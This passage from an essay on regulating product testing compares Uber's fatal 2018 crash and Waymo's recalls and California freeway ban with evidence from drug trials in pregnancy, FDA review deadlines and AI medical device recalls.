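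The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but the alarm didn't sound until a second later. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard. They relied on the person at the wheel to act in that second. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

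The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the employees in each car from two to one, which left one person to watch an almost uneventful drive for hours. People in that position tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had no adequate way to prevent it. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Uber's test division had no safety manager or formal safety plan.

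The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It recommended that the state require developers to submit an application explaining how they will manage the risks of a crash and an inattentive operator, and have experts review the plan before approving it.

Uber could have found this fault without testing on public roads. Pushing a dummy across a closed track at night, outside a crosswalk, would have shown that the software didn't account for such pedestrians and that it paused before braking. After the crash, Uber ran its revised software in a simulation of the same scene, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

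The crash also set back Uber's testing far more than a permit would have, which shows that a loosely supervised trial can end up providing less experience than a strict one. Uber stopped its trials in every city, and Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. The company did not return to public roads in self-driving mode until December 2018, when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two people in each car. Kalra had warned of this kind of setback.

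California's permit would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. In 2018 the state required a trained safety driver and reports on crashes and disengagements, but it did not require two people per car or check whether the driver was watching the road. Uber also did much of its driving in Arizona, which by itself made a crash there more likely. The NTSB's recommendation is better evidence for a rule requiring companies to explain how they will supervise their safety drivers.

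### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record in the United States. Its latest comparison with comparable human drivers covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone, 95% fewer that cause serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injure a pedestrian.

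Waymo produced the comparison itself. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with human crash rates estimated from police records and traffic data in the places where it operates. It adjusts the human rates for the mix of areas its cars drive in and for injuries that people don't report to the police. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

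Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the figures are hard to interpret because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. This is less of a problem now that the fleet is larger. Waymo added 15 to 20 million miles a month between February and June 2026, so even a version that lasts only a month now covers enough miles to detect a large rise in the injury rate.

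Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison, but Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other stopped vehicles.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and Reimer thinks the public will demand a tougher standard than the average. For the service to expand, he said, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

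Even so, the differences in injuries are too large for any of these objections to explain fully. On city streets, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The record is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo drove nearly half of the 270 million miles before it offered passengers freeway trips in November 2025. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus or between construction workers without hitting anyone.

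### School buses and floods

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, when Waymo's fleet had driven about 127 million driverless miles, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

Waymo traced the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive off.

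So the fault was new, and the millions of miles driven on earlier software couldn't have revealed it. This is an example of Koopman's point about updates, and it weakens the idea that a developer can make a system safe through road testing and then stop worrying.

Field monitoring worked well at first. It detected the 22 September event even though police had not issued a ticket. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then police or other authorities had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

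But Waymo could have found this fault without real children at a bus stop. It had years of recordings of school buses, and a simulated bus with its stop arm out would have shown whether the new release remained stopped. Whatever checks Waymo ran before the release missed the fault.

The update may not have worked either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether it had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

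Another fault was that a Waymo on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April 2026, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service for every affected car (NHTSA, 2026), but it still had no permanent remedy when it announced the recall in May. The company thus limited its cars' exposure to the conditions in which they were failing, much as a cautious regulator would have done.

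### Freeway construction zones

Waymo drove on freeways for years before it carried passengers on them. Its cars' first known incursions into construction zones came about five months after that service began, when the fleet had driven about 200 million miles on all kinds of road. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix passed a ramp closure sign and drove into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures.

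That did not stop seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between the cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding different hazards on the freeway. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger, who described a car that broke through the cones, swerved around trucks and "sped away from the cops".

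Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on a freeway without a human. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still described the remedy as under development, although Waymo had begun installing new software the day before. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

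All the cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but passengers had to wait until late July, when Holt (2026) reported the service's return in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

The remedy failed within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, citing the company's next recall filing, that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed the software again so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 9 November three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. These were almost certainly the three cars that the DMV says entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although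 Sataua dates that incident to 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and reports him saying that they had recurred despite the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. Both statements are true, and the DMV was concerned about what might later happen to a construction worker.

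The order did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order will remain in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its correction works, with evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although no regulator there had told it to.

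On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed freeway lanes. It filed a separate recall because a car had crashed after following a police officer's directions at a junction, when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the junction fault on 6 November. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for the freeway fault, and California's order remained in force.

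### How Waymo could show that the fault is gone

The order restricts Waymo's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing, but not its testing with a safety driver. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

Engineers can still see most of this failure when the safety driver takes over. The failure begins when the car starts to move towards the cones, and the safety driver can wait until then to intervene. Engineers can then count the attempt as a failure, whatever might have happened next.

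The driving needed is also manageable. The fleet had 11 known incursions in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three, about 11 days of driving at the same volume without an incursion would show with 95% confidence that the new software is better than the old. Showing that it is ten times better would take about 110 such days.

A test fleet of 220 cars, roughly a twentieth of Waymo's total, would need 20 times as long as the full fleet to pass the same number of road closures if it drove like ordinary robotaxis. But Waymo can send test cars to roadworks on purpose. If each one passed 20 closures for every one that an ordinary robotaxi passes, the smaller fleet could do the same tests in the same time. These are rough figures, since they assume that Waymo noticed every incursion and that closures are about equally difficult.

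Waymo also has recordings from the 24 known incursions of April, May and the autumn, and can check in simulation whether the new software stays out of the closed lane in each. That test is necessary but weak, because Waymo wrote the June software in response to the first 13 incursions and it didn't prevent the other 11. A regulator would learn more from testing the new software on closures the engineers hadn't seen when they wrote it.

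Shadow mode suits this fault better than most, because testers only need to know whether the software would have steered into the closed lane while a human drove past it. A closed track would work well for testing the encounter with the police, since officers could stage it with a few patrol cars.

None of this shows how well the whole service works when a remote assistant has to get a car out of a construction zone and the car is empty or carries only a passenger. A safety driver can sit still and let the remote staff try, but at some point the DMV will have to allow driverless cars back onto the freeway. It could start with a few, on roads without planned closures, and raise the number as results come in. This would be the kind of moving ceiling that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

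The order also applies only in California. Waymo could resume in Phoenix or Austin whenever it judged its cars ready, then show California the results, so it can still get most of the information it needs to correct this fault. The order may delay the discovery of other freeway faults, since fewer Waymo cars drive on freeways, and it moves passengers onto slower roads, where the risks are different.

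### What the comparison supports

Comparing outcomes by state can't show whether strict permits make cars safer or more dangerous. Uber went to Arizona after California had stopped it, so Arizona's results include a company that had already refused to follow a simple rule. Waymo drove in both states, and all its production cars receive its latest software. A fix prompted by an incident in Phoenix therefore reaches San Francisco too, and each state's permits affect how the cars drive in both.

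That sharing gives critics of strict rules a fair point, since California's rules may look harmless partly because Arizona's were loose. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, well before it could do so in San Francisco, and California benefited from what the company learned in Phoenix. If every state had been as strict as New York, companies would have had to gain that experience later or do without it.

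The freeway faults also support the critics' premise that some failures appear only with a great deal of real use. Waymo had been driving on freeways for years, but the incursions appeared only once thousands of cars were in service. Under a cap of a few dozen cars, the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Waymo's record gives less support to the premise that use makes the system safer. Waymo knew about the closure problem in April, restricted its service and changed its procedures, but had a worse day in May. It then rewrote the software and had 11 more incursions in the autumn. The school bus correction may not have worked either. In both cases Waymo already had the data but lacked a correction that worked and a reliable way to check it before release. More miles would have produced more incidents of a kind the engineers already knew about.

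No case in this record shows a strict permit producing a less safe vehicle. The first known freeway incursions happened in Arizona, which had no testing permit. California's permit didn't keep Waymo off freeways until the cars had repeatedly failed there. Uber's fatal crash followed a move to a state with weaker oversight, which suggests that looser rules may be less safe, but one crash by one badly run programme is weak evidence.

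New York may eventually provide a better test. Suppose the state allows a company to open a full driverless service after driving only a handful of supervised cars there. If that service injures more people in its first year than the company's services did when they opened in comparable cities with looser rules, critics of strict testing limits will have evidence they now lack.

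## What drug and device regulation shows about restricted trials

For decades, medical researchers have kept pregnant women out of most drug trials to protect them and their babies. But once a drug is on sale, doctors can generally prescribe it to pregnant patients. Waggoner and Lyerly report in *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the “Shadows of Thalidomide”* that fewer than 10% of the drugs approved since 1980 have enough data to show whether they cause birth defects. This exclusion is the strongest evidence that limiting trials can make a product more dangerous in use.

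### Three drugs in pregnancy

Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello (2025), in *Sins of Omission*, estimated how much harm the exclusion caused in three cases. They compared what happened with what would probably have happened after a randomised trial, which assigns volunteers by chance to the drug or to a comparison group. In their model, a trial affects health by exposing participants to possible harm and by producing results that change how many people take the drug afterwards.

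Bilinski and colleagues' standard trial has 200 women in each group. US guidelines on treating HIV in pregnancy use the same number, because studying 200 women who take a drug early in pregnancy gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of major birth defects. They assumed that doctors and patients would respond to a statistically significant result, or to an investigation after two rare and severe injuries in the treated group.

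Thalidomide, which European doctors prescribed for morning sickness between 1956 and 1962, harmed about 8,000 babies, of whom 3,000 died soon after birth. Under the model's assumptions, it caused a characteristic limb defect in one in six exposed babies, compared with one in 50,000 otherwise. At that rate, a completed trial with 200 treated women would have harmed about 33 children. If the result had kept the drug off the market, the trial would have spared almost all of the 8,000.

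A smaller trial, with 50 treated women, would have been even better. It would have harmed about eight children, and the chance of seeing at least two cases would still have been above 99%. A completed trial with 1,000 treated women would have harmed about 167 children, and doctors would have learned nothing else important from it. In practice, researchers would probably have stopped any of these trials early.

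The COVID-19 vaccines were safe in pregnancy, but the first trials had excluded pregnant women. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, authorised the vaccines in December 2020 without advising pregnant women against them. The country's public health agency did not recommend vaccination in pregnancy until August 2021, and pregnant women got vaccinated at a lower rate than other women. Bilinski and colleagues estimate that a trial would have prevented 71 maternal deaths and 139 stillbirths between March and November 2021 if it had closed that gap, about a fifth of those caused by COVID-19.

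This estimate is based on the assumption that the missing trial caused the whole gap, although some pregnant women might have refused the vaccine anyway. But pregnant women were more willing than the comparison group to get a flu vaccine in 2019, which makes the assumption more plausible.

The third drug, dolutegravir, is an HIV treatment that Botswana began offering to all adults with the virus in 2016. Two years later, a study of births there found neural tube defects, which affect the brain and spine, in four of 426 babies whose mothers had taken it. That rate, 0.94%, was about ten times the usual one. The World Health Organization advised caution, and many countries refused to give the drug to women of childbearing age. Larger studies then found no increased risk, and the organisation reversed its advice in 2019. Women's use of the drug still lagged behind men's.

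The alarm was reasonable at the time. At the usual rate of one case per 1,000 births, four or more cases among 426 babies would occur by chance in only about one in 1,000 such studies. But health agencies monitor many drugs for many kinds of birth defect, so a few alarms this strong will be false.

Bilinski and colleagues estimate that this one led to 3,228 deaths over five years because women went without a better drug. The figure is uncertain, since they extrapolated worldwide from an estimated 16 deaths in a survey sample. A trial with 200 women in each group would have had less than a 1% chance of detecting a tenfold increase in these defects, but one with 1,000 in each group would have had an 83% chance.

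Data from unplanned exposure therefore misled doctors about dolutegravir until more data of the same kind corrected the error. If the drug had caused the defects, the delay would have done serious harm, because about 22,800 pregnant women had taken it before the alarm, roughly 23 times as many as a large trial would have exposed.

Only thalidomide fits the claim that restricting trials makes a product less safe. With the vaccines and dolutegravir, people lost the benefits of a safe product because they lacked evidence that it was safe. Bilinski and colleagues chose three well-known cases in which evidence would clearly have mattered, and they present their figures as illustrations rather than precise estimates. But the thalidomide result doesn't depend on precise figures, because almost any trial that included the right patients would reveal a harm that affects one in six.

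### Use without trials

Excluding pregnant women from trials did so much damage because women took the drugs anyway. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Excluding pregnant and nursing people from clinical trials causes more harm*, Bilinski says, "Every time a pregnant person takes an untested medication it's an uncontrolled experiment". The limit on trials didn't reduce exposure to thalidomide. Women took it unmonitored instead of in a trial where researchers would have followed their babies, and doctors took years to recognise the pattern of birth defects.

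Limits on testing self-driving cars, unlike those on testing drugs in pregnancy, usually apply to commercial use too. If California refuses a company permission to test driverless cars, the company can't sell rides in them there either, so nobody uses an untested car in the meantime. The state's ban on driverless trucks on residential streets covers both testing and commercial service. The comparison with pregnancy would hold if a regulator restricted tests near schools but let approved trucks drive past schools.

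The US National Academies' *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024) looked for lawsuits over drugs taken during pregnancy. It found no reported claims over research injuries since 1962, but more than 1,000 cases involving drugs already on the market. It concluded that excluding pregnant women from trials shifts both the risk and the potential liability from small, closely watched studies to ordinary medical practice.

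The comparison may overstate how legally safe trials are for companies. Very few pregnant women took part in trials, so few could have been injured and sued, and a search of reported cases misses private settlements. Lowry (2024), in *Urgent Action Needed from NIH, FDA, Congress, and HHS to Improve Inclusion*, also notes that the evidence was incomplete because data were limited. Still, the search results give companies little reason to think that trials carry the greater legal risk.

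Regulators caused only part of the exclusion of pregnant women from trials, and loosening a restriction won't make companies run trials they don't want to run. According to Waggoner and Lyerly, a 1975 federal rule barred pregnant women from research unless it met certain criteria, and 1977 FDA guidelines kept all women who could become pregnant out of early trials. The FDA changed its policy in 1993, but researchers kept excluding pregnant women. The National Academies found that companies have since avoided including them because of cost, lack of expertise, fear for their reputations and an exaggerated fear of lawsuits.

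The National Academies therefore want more regulation here. They recommend that Congress let the FDA *require* research on drugs in pregnancy, and that the studies begin by the end of phase 3, the last stage before approval, unless there is evidence of danger. In a 2025 draft guideline, the international body that harmonises drug rules also favoured including pregnant women in trials.

### The drug the United States kept out

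Thalidomide is also the best-known case of a strict regulator preventing harm. The American company William S. Merrell applied to sell it in 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the FDA. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She had noticed that it relied largely on anecdotes and testimonials. In 1961, after reading reports of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

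Merrell withdrew its application for thalidomide after doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide affected more than 10,000 pregnancies worldwide. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) counts 12 victims in the United States, where Merrell had distributed samples through doctors.

Hooper and Henderson doubt that the FDA deserves much credit. They point out that the agency had not rejected thalidomide and that it learned about the birth defects when the public did, and they think it would probably have approved the drug eventually. They also repeat a former colleague's story that Kelsey delayed the application because she had lost some of the papers. The story is weak evidence, partly because Hooper and Henderson say Kelsey was at a drug company after her FDA career, and she was 90 when that career ended.

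Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide protected Americans, and the evidence of harm did come from babies in Germany and Australia. Gans's observation that each country would rather others took the risk fits this case well. If every country had waited, the drug would have harmed nobody, but its danger would have stayed unknown unless someone had run a trial.

Hooper and Henderson also quote two drug researchers who thought a typical set of trials might have missed the birth defects because they were so infrequent, but Kelsey said that doctors should have recognised them "in a well-controlled clinical study involving comparatively few patients during early pregnancy". Both views can be right, because the defects were rare among all the people who took thalidomide, most of whom weren't in early pregnancy, but very common among the babies exposed at the wrong time. A small trial in women at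 that stage of pregnancy could therefore have revealed defects that a very large trial in other patients would have missed.

The thalidomide disaster happened through wide early use of the drug, so it supports strict control of sales and a small, well-chosen trial.

### The drug lag

The disaster led Congress to strengthen the FDA in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the agency had not objected in time. The FDA also gained authority over clinical trials.

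Critics soon argued that the new rules kept good drugs from patients. According to Hooper and Henderson, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that approvals of new drugs were 61% lower than they would have been without the law. Around the same time, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs reached British patients first, a delay known as the "drug lag".

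Peltzman's figure depends on a projection of what companies would have developed without the law, and it gives a trivial drug the same weight as a lifesaving one. Hooper and Henderson accept his conclusion that the law cut good drugs along with bad ones. They also say they know of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since. That is a fair challenge to the FDA, but it doesn't show that the rules made drugs more dangerous.

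The drug lag mainly deprived Americans of benefits rather than safety, and sometimes the wait protected them. British doctors began prescribing the heart drug practolol in 1970, and it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker restricted its use. The FDA had never approved it.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug approvals by having drug companies pay fees to the FDA. In return, the agency had to decide on most new drugs within 12 months, later cut to 10, and on important ones within six. If it missed its targets, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its staff.

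In a 2008 study of whether the deadlines made drugs less safe, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that after corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

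A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that the deadlines had changed when the FDA made decisions. After 1992, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, a peak that had not existed before. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, those approved within two months of a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a *boxed warning*, the strongest warning on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

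Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would push their approvals towards the deadline and make the deadline look harmful. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. The comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably difficult too.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli were unconvinced. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they called clear errors in the data and added other possible explanations, after which the effect was neither robust nor statistically significant. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures in 2008 also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near a deadline, but too few to rule out chance. The question remains open because withdrawals are so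 rare that a few disputed cases can change the result.

Even if Carpenter is right, these studies concern rushed reviews of trials that companies had already finished. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the deadlines mainly cut short the final discussions about warnings and how to manage risks. A regulator could allow many trials and still review the results without rushing.

The question has become more pressing since June 2025, when the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, which it aims to review within one or two months. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that one main trial, instead of the traditional two, would normally be enough for approval. It will take years to find out whether either change affects safety, because serious problems often take that long to appear.

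### Harms found after approval

Drug trials regularly miss harms. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, based on preliminary evidence of benefit. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually adding a warning to the label. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Half of the first actions came more than 2.2 years after approval.

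Drugs for rare diseases have a similar record. According to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, 69% of those approved between 1999 and 2018 later had a safety-related change to their labels. But only 14.5% had a serious one, such as a new or stronger boxed warning, and none left the market permanently for safety reasons. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that antibody drugs received new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases the label already carried a milder warning about the same danger, and the rate for boxed warnings without an earlier one was only 0.9% a year.

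The size of the trials explains much of this. A trial with 3,000 treated patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer it.

These figures support the critics' premise that some failures appear only in wide use. They don't show that looser limits on trials would help, because drug regulators rarely stop a company from running a larger trial. Companies keep trials small because patients are expensive to recruit and longer trials delay sales. To find more of these harms before approval, regulators would have to require larger trials, which is the opposite of what critics usually ask for.

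The alternative is to learn more from patients after approval. A 2007 law gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale and to require changes to their labels. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found the law had not changed the overall time to the first safety action, although some kinds of action came sooner. That result is hard to interpret because better monitoring should reveal problems earlier, but safer drugs would have fewer problems to find.

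The FDA can approve a cancer drug early on a sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show that patients do better. Until that trial is finished, patients take a drug whose benefit nobody has confirmed. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way, 33 had gained full approval for their original use, 11 had lost approval for that use and eight were still waiting.

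Early approval can also make the confirmatory trial harder to run. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to accept a 50% chance of receiving something else, and a company that is already selling it has little reason to hurry. Wider access can therefore reduce learning about the drug unless the regulator makes sure the trial is under way first. Since December 2022 the FDA has been able to require this before granting early approval.

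### Access outside trials

Some patients can't wait for approval or join a trial. Under the FDA's *expanded access* programme, a doctor can ask to treat a seriously ill patient with an experimental drug. The company must agree to supply it, and the FDA and an ethics board review the request. The FDA allows about 99% of requests. Doctors and companies must report serious unexpected reactions, so the agency receives some safety data.

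The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients take unapproved drugs without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. A patient must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, and the company must still be developing it and agree to provide it. Few patients have used the law, partly because companies can refuse and most requests already succeed through the FDA's expanded access program.

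Right to Try produces very little information. Once a year, a drug's manufacturer tells the FDA how many doses it supplied, how many patients it treated, what the drug was for and which serious adverse events it knows of. The FDA publishes a brief summary. The law also stops the agency from holding a patient's outcome against the drug when it decides on approval, unless a senior official finds that the outcome is critical to judging safety. This rule reassures companies that a death won't ruin their application, but it also discourages the FDA from learning from it.

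Even detailed reports would be hard to interpret, because these patients are very ill and, without a comparison group, doctors often can't tell whether the drug or the disease caused a death. Sudden, unusual harm is easier to recognise. FDA staff reviewed a decade of expanded access requests and found only two drugs whose development the agency had paused because of harm seen in the programme.

The largest expanded access programme answered a question about safety but couldn't establish whether the treatment worked. In 2020, American hospitals gave more than 90,000 COVID-19 patients blood plasma from people who had recovered. Researchers followed the first 20,000 and found that severe transfusion reactions were rare. But every patient in the programme received plasma, so there was no comparison group to show whether it saved lives. Randomised trials later found that plasma didn't reduce deaths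 among hospital patients in general. Randomly assigning a few thousand patients to receive plasma or not would have answered that question sooner.

Right to Try humanely gives dying patients another chance, but as a way to make drugs safer, it has almost none of the features of a trial. AI developers who ask for wider use to gather safety data should therefore say what they will record and what they will compare it with.

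### Medical devices under lighter review

Medical devices are a better test of deregulation, because the FDA has loosened the rules for some types and not for others. Companies usually need clinical evidence to sell a high-risk (Class III) device. For a moderate-risk (Class II) device, they generally need only show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, a process called 510(k) clearance. Most low-risk (Class I) devices require little more than registration.

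Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class. Rogers compared each type, before and after the move, with similar types whose class had not changed. The FDA moved twelve types, including some contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. It moved a larger group from Class II to Class I.

Patents and new devices more than doubled after device types moved from Class III to Class II, and many of the companies were new. Safety didn't change consistently. Serious adverse events may have increased, and hospitalisations rose in Rogers's preferred comparison, but 12 device types are too few to be sure.

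More surprisingly, moving devices from Class II to Class I reduced reports of hospitalisations linked to them by 61% to 71%, compared with what Rogers would have expected. Deaths probably fell too, though they were already rare, at about one every five years for each type of device. Inventors also became about twice as likely to mention safety in their patents.

Rogers attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company whose Class II device had FDA clearance could often use the clearance as a defence in court. When the device moved to Class I, the company lost that protection and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had lost the legal protection, safety didn't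 change.

If Rogers is right, lighter review made devices safer by making companies pay for harm. This explanation fits the models in which liability works best when courts can trace an injury and the company can afford the damages. It doesn't support the claim that companies learned more because they could test more freely.

The data also have a serious weakness. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which responded to an earlier version of the study, Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler observed that the FDA's database of adverse events grew in stages. It began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, close to the time when many devices moved to Class I. A comparison from before these changes may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards. Rogers replies that the unchanged safety record after 2015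 makes a reporting effect less likely. Dividing the events by the number of medical procedures also gave similar results, but this check covered only 15 types of device.

The FDA also chose devices that already seemed safe for their class, so the results don't show what would happen if it deregulated a typical one. Fiedler thinks the moves from Class III to Class II are especially hard to generalise from.

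The older a type of device was when it moved, the better its safety record afterwards. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making it less safe once the type is about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63. The exact ages are uncertain, and the pattern for moves to Class I becomes unclear under another measure of safety. But the general idea makes sense, because an official review adds less once engineers know how a product fails and have written standards to prevent it. A regulator can relax the rules at that point because most of the learning has happened, whereas critics of testing limits want looser rules so that learning can begin.

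### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are much newer, and many reached the market with little testing on patients. Nearly all went through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require a company to try the device on people first. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found published clinical studies for only about half of them, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

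Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices suggest that testing before release matters, and that early use may not be the best way to make them safe. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices and found that 60 had been recalled. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might have caught.

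The link looks weaker in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Of the 903 devices it followed, 7.8% of those without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around each estimate is far larger than the gap between them.

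Recall rates depended more on whether the device included hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. In Lee and colleagues' data, companies listed on the stock market made about half of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors push listed companies to launch too early, but large companies may also sell more units and be better at finding faults, so equally faulty devices from small companies could go unnoticed.

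"Clinical validation" often doesn't mean a field trial either. Many companies test their software on stored scans from past patients, which exposes nobody to its mistakes. Recalled devices tested this way averaged 1.9 recalls each, compared with 2.0 for those tested on new patients and 3.4 for those with no reported validation. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the cheaper, safer test worked worse. For software that reads scans, stored scans may replace much of the early field testing.

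In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that companies can skip device review for more of the software that advises doctors. Both recall studies drew their devices from the FDA's list of authorised products, so they would miss software sold without review, and researchers will have a harder time finding out if it harms patients.

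## What staged software releases catch and what they miss

Many software companies voluntarily release software in stages, starting with a small field trial and expanding it as the results come in. They have run enough of these trials to know which faults the trials miss.

### How a staged release works

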